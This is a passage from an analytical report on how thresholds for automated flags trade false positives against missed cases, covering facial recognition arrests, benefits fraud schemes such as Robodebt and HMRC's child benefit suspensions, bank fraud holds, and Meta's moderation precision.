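With so few false alerts, a utilitarian might ask whether the threshold is too strict. A five-minute stop is a small harm beside a missed chance to arrest a rapist, so a slightly looser threshold could do more good than harm. The number of arrests isn't enough to tell whether it would, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. The force could estimate this by adding volunteers to the watchlist and sending them past the cameras. It would also have to test whether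 false alerts remain balanced between groups at thresholds below 0.6.

The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten people with false alerts were black. The police force replied that ten is a very small sample and that the imbalance is not statistically significant. But if 40% of the people scanned were black and everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of the ten would be black only about 1.2% of the time. If half were black, it would happen about 5.5% of the time. The force's reply is therefore convincing only if black people made up a very large share of those who passed the cameras. A watchlist with many black people on it could also expose black passers-by to more false alerts without any fault in the algorithm, but the innocent people stopped would suffer the same harm.

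### Weighing arrests against stops and scans

In that year, none of the ten people was arrested. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. On almost any ethical view, this harm is small compared with the benefit of 962 arrests, more than a quarter of them for violence against women and girls. One of the people arrested had avoided the courts for nearly ten years in a harassment case.

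But a threshold can't guarantee that a stop is short. In February 2024, before the period those figures cover, a false alert led officers to stop Shaun Thompson, who works to prevent knife crime. SW Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. The officers' response harmed him far more than the alert did. The force could reduce this harm by telling officers to end a stop once someone proves who they are. Thompson later lost a High Court challenge to the force's policy.

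Critics object mainly to the scanning of everyone else. Big Brother Watch (2025) says that cameras treating millions of innocent people as suspects could make London feel like "an open prison". It adds that most people flagged were not wanted for arrest. That is true, since about 1,100 of the correct alerts led to no arrest, but many of those alerts had another purpose, as watchlists also include offenders whose court conditions the police want to check. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The other 27 were correctly matched, though some may still have resented the stop.

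Police in London scanned about 3,200 faces for each arrest. Thames Valley Police began live scanning in December 2025. When Wilding and Booth wrote about it, the force had scanned around 100,000 faces and made six arrests, or nearly 17,000 faces per arrest. A full aggregationist who thinks each scan does a little harm has to ask whether the good from an average arrest outweighs the harm from 3,200 scans, and may approve of scanning in London but not in Thames Valley.

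A partial aggregationist would look at what the arrests were for, since many were for something less urgent than preventing a rape. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that the courts wanted 549 of the people arrested and the force itself wanted 347. A person wanted by a court may be a violent offender or may have missed a hearing over something minor. The force would have a stronger case if it published how many arrests probably prevented serious harm and limited its watchlists accordingly.

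### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The most severe harms on record come from retrospective searches in the United States. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler list 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after a false match. Jalil Richardson's case, which became public soon afterwards, brought the total to 15. The table gives the time in custody for eight of them.

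| Person | Arrest | Police who relied on the match | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | February 2019 | Woodbridge, New Jersey | 10 days |
| Michael Oliver | July 2019 | Detroit | 3 days |
| Robert Williams | January 2020 | Detroit | About 30 hours |
| Kimberlee Williams | June 2021 | Three Maryland counties | About 6 months |
| Jason Killinger | September 2023 | Reno, Nevada | 12 hours |
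| Robert Dillon | August 2024 | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | Overnight |
| Angela Lipps | July 2025 | Fargo, North Dakota | 163 days |
| Jalil Richardson | Charges dropped May 2026 | Jacksonville, Florida | 83 days |

Three of these people spent months in jail partly because police in one state arrested them on behalf of police in another. Transferring a prisoner takes weeks, and neither the officers making the arrest nor the jail staff had investigated the crime. A distant suspect is also more likely to be the wrong one, because a national database contains lookalikes from across the country. Police should check a match again if the suspect lives hundreds of miles from the crime.

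US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting, she told reporters (WITN, *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime*, 2026). Police in Fargo suspected her of bank thefts in North Dakota, where she had never been. The face search started from a fake identity card the thief had used. A neighbouring police force ran the search and found Lipps's social media photograph, according to the lawsuit described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). The lawsuit says that a Fargo detective then obtained a warrant without investigating properly, even though Lipps's build and tattoos differed from those of the woman on camera.

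Tampa Free Press' *Face of a stranger* reports that she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without bail before her transfer to North Dakota. The false match may not explain all of that time because, according to her lawsuit, officials were also resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. In North Dakota she could not pay a $100,000 bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges after her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee. By the time she left jail on Christmas Eve, she had lost her home and car.

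The Jerusalem Post reported that Fargo's police chief admitted to errors in the case. The department told A&E that it had since adopted a formal policy on face matching. Lipps is suing the city for $10 million. In early December 2026 the city asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

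The two Jacksonville cases show how a score can mislead police. Robert Dillon was a "93% match" for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been there. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) says such a score is not a probability. If the culprit is not in the database, a 93% match has no chance of being right. Richardson's wife says officers told them he was an "85% match" for a car thief. His timecards proved that he had been at work nearly 400 miles away in North Carolina. Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him* reports that he lost his job and his family became homeless. When the station asked the sheriff's office what score it requires to treat a match as reliable, the office said it was working on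 an answer.

In both cases a witness then picked the wrong man from a set of photographs, though the witness in Dillon's case had not seen the crime. The complaint explains why these choices don't independently confirm the software's match. Police place the suspect's photograph among "fillers", pictures of innocent people who look like the suspect. The software chose the suspect for resembling the culprit, whereas the fillers were chosen only for resembling the suspect, so the suspect usually looks most like the culprit. A witness who picks the suspect's photograph is therefore repeating the software's mistake. According to the complaint, this happened in more than half of the 15 known cases.

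Evidence that does not depend on appearance is much better. The complaint alleges that police searched a number-plate database, found no sign of Dillon's vehicles near the restaurant, and did not tell the judge who issued the warrant. Jacksonville Beach already had a written rule that a match was only a lead, but the rule did not specify what other evidence officers needed, so it gave Dillon little protection. Detroit and Indiana now go further and forbid arrests based only on a face match and a photo line-up.

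A federal judge in Kentucky came to a similar view on 6 November 2026. Police in the city of Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's claim against a detective. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective was not immune from the lawsuit at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable. If other courts follow this reasoning, even a very high match score will not justify an arrest by itself, and the threshold will only determine which leads police investigate.

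### False leads that nobody counts

Osorio is not among the 15 people on the earlier list, so the known total is at least 16. The real number is probably higher. Kimberlee Williams's wrongful arrest became public in April 2026, almost five years after it happened, and some people may never learn that a face search led police to them. Yu and Wessler say that police did not tell the court about the face search when they applied for a warrant in Williams's case.

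The 16 arrests are also not evidence that errors are rare. Florida's system alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, and nobody publishes how many of them point to innocent people. Most false leads probably end when an officer rejects the match, which does little harm. Others may lead to an interview or a home search but no arrest, and none of the counts include these. The benefits are uncertain too, because there is no reliable count of the crimes that police solved only because of a match.

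A police force could fill much of this gap by recording the score of every candidate it investigates, what officers did next and whether the person turned out to be innocent. Within a year or so, a large force would know how many culprits and innocent people score between any two thresholds. The National Police Chiefs' Council needed those numbers in 2024, when it had to decide whether 10,500 lost leads a month were worth recovering.

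## Judging fraud detection in benefits and payments

Benefits agencies usually learn more about their false positives than police forces do, because a claim review ends with a decision on whether the payments were correct. In several large British schemes, most flagged claims turned out to be legitimate. How those claimants fared depended heavily on whether the agency kept paying them during the review.

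### How agencies choose whom to check

An agency can use a model that gives each claim a risk score. It can also match its records against another organisation's, for example by comparing declared savings with bank data. Or it can apply a fixed rule, such as treating parents who seem to have been abroad for 12 weeks as possible emigrants. Fixed rules have thresholds too, and raising this one from 12 weeks to 20 would spare some families who had taken a long trip but miss some who had moved away.

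The cost formula would set these thresholds by weighing the harm of each error. DWP publishes savings targets and staff numbers but no such weighing. It has committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion from its work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31, according to an answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

Targeted Case Review is a programme that checks existing Universal Credit claims. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the programme grew from seven staff in February 2022 to 3,100 in April 2024, and that a contractor had added about 2,600 more by January 2025. By March 2025 they had reviewed 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million, or about £505 per claim reviewed. The Department for Work and Pensions expects the programme to save £13.6 billion by March 2030.

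In 2024–25 the reviewers found something wrong with 20% of the claims they checked, compared with the 24% DWP had expected. The other 80% were correct. A random sample also had errors in 24% of claims, but this doesn't show that the targeting was worse than chance, because the sample counted errors as small as 10p, while the reviews look for larger ones.

A savings target can lead an agency to set its threshold for reviewing claims too low. If the agency is short of its target, it can keep working down its list to claims that are less and less likely to be wrong. Anything it finds counts towards the target, with no deduction for the time and worry of people whose claims were correct. How far down the list it gets then depends on how many staff it has. In November 2026 DWP was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff still making every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP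 Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

### Housing benefit flags that were mostly wrong

DWP has also used an algorithm to flag housing benefit claims for review. According to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), two out of three high-risk claims in a pilot were for the wrong amount, and DWP cited this result to justify using the algorithm everywhere. But the Guardian reported that two-thirds of the claims flagged over the next three years were legitimate and that more than 200,000 people had wrongly faced an investigation.

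For every two incorrect claims, staff checked four correct ones, rather than the one expected from the pilot's precision. Anyone who judges a threshold by a pilot should expect precision to decline somewhat and measure it again once the system runs at full scale.

The fruitless checks cost about £4.4 million, or roughly £22 each. On average, one check in three found an incorrect claim, so finding each one cost about £66 if all checks cost the same. Correcting somebody's rent support could easily save more than that, so the wasted money is a fairly weak argument against the algorithm. The stronger argument is the burden on 200,000 people who had to answer questions about their homes and finances, which staff costs don't include.

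### The Universal Credit advances model

DWP's model for advances, the early payments that new Universal Credit claimants receive and later repay, also sends people to a human check. DWP paid out 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. The employee who decides receives the high-risk requests mixed with some that the model scored as low-risk, and doesn't see the score or know that the model made the referral. This is a good safeguard because staff can't simply agree with the software.

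DWP says requests flagged by its model are fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in a random sample. It describes the sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half of the sample were high-risk, the ratio could not exceed two, so DWP presumably means that it samples the same fraction of each group.

The 2.9 is also not the share of flags that are correct, which depends on how common fraud is. DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances came to no more than £60 million in 2024–25, or 7.5% of the money. If about 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, around 22% of flags would be correct (2.9 × 7.5%), and nearly four in five people flagged would be honest. This is a rough estimate, since the £60 million leaves out the frauds that DWP stopped.

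DWP counts a flag as correct whenever the employee refuses the request, so the model looks better when an employee wrongly turns down an honest person it flagged.

DWP has compared how often the model flags different groups and how often those flags are correct. In this table, a value of 1 means a group's result is the same as the comparison group's.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of a flag | Chance that a flag is correct |
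|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP treats a result as good if both figures are above 1 or both are below it. By that test, the model works badly for people aged 55 to 65 and for non-UK nationals, and DWP has promised to retrain it. But the results for couples pass, even though flags on couples are correct only about a quarter as often as flags on single claimants. This suggests that the model is badly calibrated for couples and scores them much too high. DWP's test doesn't detect the problem because the model also flags couples slightly less often, so both figures are below 1.

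The result for non-UK nationals is harder to judge. Flags on them are about as reliable as flags on anyone else, so the cost formula doesn't justify changing their threshold. Yet an honest non-UK national is more than twice as likely as an honest UK national to have to wait for a check. In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiries into the issue without further action (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). DWP could test only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few flagged people had answered its questions about the others.

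DWP's top official, Schofield (2025), told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. DWP credits the model with helping to more than halve advances fraud, but savings this small suggest that other controls account for nearly all of the fall, unless the model also deters people from trying.

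*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP, when asked, would not say whether the model had saved more than it cost. If 22% of flags are correct, about 8,000 honest people a year wait for a check, and the model saves roughly £200 per honest person delayed, before running costs. The usual wait is one extra day. That could be a reasonable trade, although a day matters to somebody who has asked for an advance to buy food.

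### The department's defence

DWP's main defence is that fraud and error cost billions and that a person makes every decision. It overpaid £9.9 billion in 2025–26, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). That total is a strong reason to check claims, but it can't justify the threshold of a model that saves less than £2 million a year. Not all overpayments are fraud, either. The National Audit Office attributes £1.9 billion of the £9.5 billion overpaid in 2024–25 to claimants' honest mistakes and £1.0 billion to mistakes by officials.

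Having a human decide is a better defence, at least for advances, because an employee looks at the evidence before refusing anyone, though the check itself is still a burden.

DWP is also secretive about its models. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that DWP went to court to withhold details of the risks in the advances model's data. An earlier internal analysis, which had also found disparities, became public only through a freedom of information request, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In its official record of the model, published in December 2025, DWP withholds how many requests the model scores and what data it was trained on.

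DWP argues that such details could help fraudsters. This is convincing for the signals the model uses, but knowing the model's precision would not help anyone evade it. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals proved right, and how the results differed between groups. DWP replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures.

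### Michigan's false fraud findings

Between 2013 and 2015, the US state of Michigan let software called MiDAS decide that people had committed unemployment fraud. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' records and treated differences as suspicious. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, so a person who worked in January and truthfully claimed benefits in March appeared to have hidden wages.

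The agency then sent the claimant a questionnaire and gave them ten days to reply. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that claimants had stopped using. If a claimant didn't answer, the software could find them guilty of fraud. Claimants therefore had to prove their innocence, often without knowing that anyone had accused them. Those found guilty had to repay the disputed money plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect it. Some people went bankrupt.

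A later review of 22,427 findings that the software made alone concluded that 93% were wrong. Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people, counting cases in which staff played some part. Penalties raised a state fund from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year, so the scheme looked profitable while it lasted. Michigan later refunded about $21 million, and agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

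### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. After a fraud of about €4 million by organised gangs caused a political outcry in 2013, the authority pursued suspected fraud aggressively and expected its extra investigators to pay for themselves. A risk model helped select applications for review, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency.

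The most damaging rule applied after a parent came under suspicion. Parents had to document every cost, and if they couldn't account for even a few hundred euros of their own contribution, the tax authority could demand the whole year's allowance back. It often did not tell them which document was missing. Families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros, and officials labelled many of them deliberate or grossly negligent offenders and so refused them an affordable payment plan. Some lost their homes or jobs.

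The country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019, after years of upholding it. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The state has since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. The cost of putting things right has risen to well over €5 billion, more than a thousand times the amount lost to the fraud that started the crackdown.

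### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt used a fixed rule instead of a risk score. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it by 26 to estimate what they had earned each fortnight. If the estimate was higher than the income the person had reported while on benefits, the government told them to explain the difference or repay a debt.

Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaged over the whole year, their income was A$1,000 a fortnight, so it looked as if they had hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight for which they had truthfully reported no income. To clear themselves, people had to find payslips that were sometimes several years old. Officials had previously checked mismatches with employers, but this took staff time. Without that step, the number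 of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

In November 2019 the government conceded in court that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. It had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Some of them may have been overpaid, but the calculation could not show who. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves while facing these debts.

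The government had forecast that the scheme would save about A$4.7 billion, but it lost about A$565 million, according to the royal commission. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay the scheme's victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

### Child benefit and the travel records

A recent British case is easier to analyse because auditors recorded what changed at each step. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays child benefit to 6.9 million families, who normally have to live in Britain. In 2024 it ran a pilot that used airline records to find claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), 54% of the cases HMRC investigated in the pilot were ineligible.

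HMRC knew that the records were unreliable. They listed flight bookings, even for people who never boarded, and missed anyone who came home by ferry or train. In the pilot, experienced staff therefore looked for evidence of a job in Britain before contacting anyone, and this cleared 13% of cases.

HMRC could not get enough experienced staff for the full launch in August 2025, so it used temporary workers. It judged the employment check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. Officials decided this at a workshop without formally assessing the risks. The records also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the launch.

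HMRC stopped each family's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, then asked for proof that they lived in Britain. Most families probably received a 14-page letter with 73 questions. People who did not respond lost the benefit. HMRC says staff made every decision to suspend, but they were acting on travel records that had not been through the main check.

By October HMRC had suspended 23,794 claims. The suspensions became a scandal after journalists exposed them in reports such as The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told MPs in September 2026 that about 14,400 of the families were eligible and 9,300, or 39%, were not. The results were worst in Northern Ireland, where people often fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claims there, and 744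 of them were valid.

HMRC apologised, paid the missing money and offered compensation to people who could show distress or a financial loss. By April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. These figures are a poor measure of the harm to 14,400 families, although HMRC cites them as a sign that complaints were few.

HMRC estimates that the first launch saved £60 million before costs. It had expected to save £128 million in the first year and £366 million over five years, and Marks expects the longer-term figure to fall as well. Unlike Robodebt, the scheme probably still made money. The saving comes to about £4,200 for each eligible family whose payments HMRC suspended, and few people would value the harm of losing £27 a week for a month or two at that much. A utilitarian comparing the scheme with doing nothing could therefore defend it.

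But HMRC had a much better option than either, which it has used since March 2026. It writes to families first and keeps paying them for at least a month while they reply. Suppose it had done this from the start, and each of the 9,300 ineligible families had two children and received £44.95 a week. An extra month of payments would have cost about £1.8 million, or £126 for each eligible family, and HMRC could have tried to recover the money. Nearly all of the £60 million came from ending claims that would otherwise have continued, which HMRC can also do after writing to families first.

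Giving families notice before suspending their payments could have protected more of them than flagging cases more accurately. When HMRC brought back a simpler employment check, it cleared 5,327 of the suspended families. If HMRC had run that check first, about half of the remaining suspensions would have been correct instead of 39%, but around 9,000 eligible families would still have lost their payments. A month's notice could have protected almost all of the 14,400 eligible families, missing only those who did not reply in time.

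### When a bank holds a payment

Banks face the opposite pattern when they look for scams, because a false positive usually only delays a payment. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money themselves, for example by posing as their bank or builder. People in Britain lost about £450 million this way in 2024, in roughly 186,000 cases. The average loss was about £2,400, but some victims lost their life savings.

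Suppose a bank's call to check a payment costs £20 in staff time and annoyance, and stops only half of scams because criminals often coach their victims to lie to the bank. If a £10,000 payment is a scam, a call prevents an average loss of £5,000, so calling is worthwhile if the probability of a scam is above 0.4%. At that threshold, calling is still right even though 249 of every 250 customers the bank calls would be sending money to somebody honest.

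Until recently, a bank that minimised its own costs had less reason to make those calls, because the victim often bore the loss. Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims up to £85,000 per claim, within five working days unless they need more time to investigate. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money split the cost equally. Banks may deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, though not if they were vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves. The rules don't cover card payments or transfers abroad.

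The refund rules put much of the cost of a false negative on the organisations that choose the threshold. But refunds are capped, so if a criminal steals a £200,000 house deposit, the customer's bank pays at most £42,500 and the customer can lose £115,000. A bank that considered only its own losses would check such payments too rarely.

The law also limits how long a bank can hold a payment. Payments normally have to arrive by the end of the next working day. Since 30 October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer has been able to take up to three more working days. It must tell the customer about the delay and how to help resolve it, unless telling them would be unlawful. It must also cover any resulting interest or charges.

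This effectively requires two thresholds, one for calling the customer and a higher one for holding the payment. A 0.4% chance of a scam may be enough for a quick call, but it is hardly reasonable grounds for a four-day hold. The duty to cover charges won't help a customer who loses a house because the deposit arrived late.

### When a bank closes an account

False positives are much more serious when a bank suspects its own customer. Banks have to report suspected money laundering to the National Crime Agency. If a bank asks the agency for permission to proceed with a transaction, it may have to wait seven working days for an answer, and another 31 days if the agency refuses. Courts can extend the wait for months. It can be a crime for the bank to tell the customer about the report, so an innocent person may find their account frozen without explanation.

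The bank may then close the account. British banks closed more than 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, compared with about 45,000 five years earlier, according to the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates them. Nobody knows how many of those customers were innocent. A bank may also record a suspected fraudster on a database run by Cifas, a fraud prevention organisation, where the entry can stay for six years. Other banks check the database, so one bank's mistake can leave a person without an account for receiving wages or paying rent.

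Someone in this position has to prove that their money came from a legitimate source without knowing what looked wrong. For contracts that began on or after 28 April 2026, banks generally have to give 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing an account, with exceptions for suspected serious crime. An innocent customer whom the bank suspects of laundering money may therefore get neither. They can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation and the removal of a Cifas entry, but they still need a bank account while they wait.

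Banks have a reason to close accounts too readily. A regulator can fine a bank heavily for keeping a money launderer, while losing an ordinary customer costs it very little. The refund rules make banks bear much of the harm from scams they miss, but no similar rule covers wrongly closed accounts.

### Accuracy compared with severity

The next table compares how often the flags were correct with what the organisation did about them.

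| Scheme | Correct flags | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit case reviews, 2024–25 | 20% | Check the claim |
| Housing benefit flags | About 33% | Check the claim |
| Child benefit, first launch | 39% | Stop payments and ask for proof |
| Child benefit, second launch | Almost half so far | Ask for proof and keep paying |
| Michigan, decisions by software alone | 7% | Find the person guilty of fraud |

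The child benefit flags were more accurate than the flags for case reviews or housing benefit, but they did more harm to each innocent family because payments stopped at once. The second launch is only a little more accurate than the first. Its accuracy figure comes from about 650 closed cases and may rise, because HMRC took longer to confirm ineligible claims in the first launch. The second launch's main improvement is that an eligible family that replies in time keeps its income.

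The Dutch case is the clearest evidence that the severity of a penalty matters separately from the accuracy of the flag. Some parents had made a small mistake, so even a perfectly accurate model would have flagged them, and the tax authority ruined them by demanding that they repay a whole year's benefits.

Accuracy matters most when the action is severe. Michigan's software was wrong 93% of the time and falsely accused nearly 21,000 people. If it had been right 93% of the time, it would have falsely accused about 1,600. On this evidence, the severity of the action mattered at least as much as the accuracy of the flag, and severity was often easier to change. HMRC needed experienced staff to make its flags more accurate, but it could have kept paying people without those staff.

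The comparison may understate the harm that reviews cause. The strain of a long review is harder to notice than a suspended payment, and DWP can also suspend payments to people who don't send the documents it asks for. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of Targeted Case Review, but that is too few to estimate how often these harms occur. DWP could find out by recording, for everyone whose claim proved correct, how long the review took and whether their payments ever stopped.

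## Judging the removal of posts, the closing of accounts and reports to the police

Online platforms can act on a flagged case by removing a post, closing the user's account or reporting the user to the police. Removing a post by mistake usually just annoys somebody. Closing an account can wipe out years of photographs or a small business, and a mistaken report can lead to an arrest.

A more severe action may not need a higher threshold, because the harm of missing a case can also rise. The values in this table are invented, with the harm of wrongly removing a post set to 1.

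| Action | Harm if the user is innocent | Harm of not acting if the user is guilty | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an insulting post | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Close an account for repeated insults | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Report a suspected child abuser | 500 | 5,000 | 9% |

Closing the account requires the most certainty because removing the posts already prevents much of the harm. Reporting to the police requires the least because a missed abuser may go on hurting a child for years. But if the police responded so harshly that a wrongful report did 5,000 units of harm, the platform would need to be 50% certain before reporting. A platform therefore can't set a sensible threshold for reporting without knowing what the police do with its reports.

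### Meta raises the bar for removing posts

Until January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used software to search for most kinds of rule-breaking posts. It then announced that it would keep searching for illegal content and very serious violations, but would rely more on user complaints for everything else. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company switched off some systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before removing a post.

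Meta wanted to remove fewer posts by mistake. In December 2024 it removed millions of items a day and estimated that, excluding its action against large spam attacks, one to two in every ten removals were mistakes. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later put the fall at more than 75%.

A fall in wrongful removals doesn't show that a platform has got better at telling good posts from bad ones, since a platform that removed nothing would have no wrongful removals. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 160 of them wrongly, and then cuts its wrongful removals to 40. If it still removes the same 840 bad posts, its precision rises from 84% to 95%. If its precision rises only to 90%, it is removing 360 bad posts and leaving up the other 480.

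Meta's precision in the third quarter of 2025 was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. These figures are global, so we can't combine them directly with the 75% fall in mistakes in the United States. But they are not far above the 80–90% implied by Meta's estimate for December 2024, which suggests that Meta reduced its mistakes partly by removing less. Meta also reported that it acted on less content across a range of policies in early 2025.

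### One in ten removals and one in a thousand posts

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that about one in ten removals was a mistake, and that Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. The second figure is much smaller because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post. If people write 100,000 posts and Meta removes 1,000 of them, 100 wrongly, the mistakes are 10% of removals and 0.1% of posts.

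The one-in-1,000 risk applies to each post, so it adds up for frequent users. At exactly that rate, a person who posted three times a day would lose about one innocent post a year. *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, puts the quarter's wrongful removals at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or roughly 570,000 a day in total.

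Meta estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of the content it has acted on. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may check an item, with a third to settle disagreements, and the measure covers most but not all of Meta's enforcement. The labels follow Meta's own rules, so a removal that follows a bad rule still counts as correct. The measure also gives every item equal weight, so wrongly removing a joke counts the same as wrongly removing a witness's video of a massacre.

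Precision has since improved, particularly on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. On Instagram, wrongful removals have therefore fallen from about 13 in every 100 to about 8. In late 2025, however, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

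### What users saw instead

Meta measures the harmful content it misses by prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. When Meta raised its thresholds, prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of content. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose much more.

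| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and its work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to its detection software |
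| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Somebody who looks at 300 items a day would have seen one or two violent ones a week in late 2024 and about four a week in mid-2026. Meta attributed a rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, but later changes in measurement make the figures hard to compare, so it is unclear how much of the overall increase came from the higher thresholds. Meta could have measured the effect by raising the thresholds for a random half of posts and comparing what people saw.

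By contrast, nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and mid-2026, after Meta started using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to find posts its older systems had missed. Meta's overall precision on Facebook did not get worse over the same period.

Prevalence is a poor measure of concentrated harm because it is an average over views. A million views of bullying comments could come from a million people who each see one insult aimed at a stranger, or from 1,000 teenagers who each read 1,000 insults about themselves. Prevalence is the same in both cases, although the second is far worse. A hate campaign against one person may also get so few views that it does not visibly change a figure based on billions of them.

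This matters for Meta's decision to wait for complaints before acting on milder violations. A single insult may be mild, but someone who receives 1,000 has to read them before reporting them. Meta still hides bullying from teenagers without waiting for a complaint, which protects some of the people most likely to suffer badly. To show how adults are faring, it could publish how many received more than, say, 50 abusive comments in a month.

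### The critics and the Oversight Board

Some critics think the fall in mistakes is misleading. Social Media Today, a trade publication, argues that Meta now acts less on hateful content and dangerous organisations, and that less enforcement means more harm. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a report in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025.

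That finding does not necessarily contradict Meta's figures. In January 2025 Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech, including what people may say about immigrants and transgender people. Meta no longer counts newly permitted comments towards prevalence, and would count removing one as a mistake. Campaigners who still count those comments as hateful will see a rise that Meta's statistics leave out. A fair comparison of error rates before and after a rule change would label the same posts under both versions of the rules.

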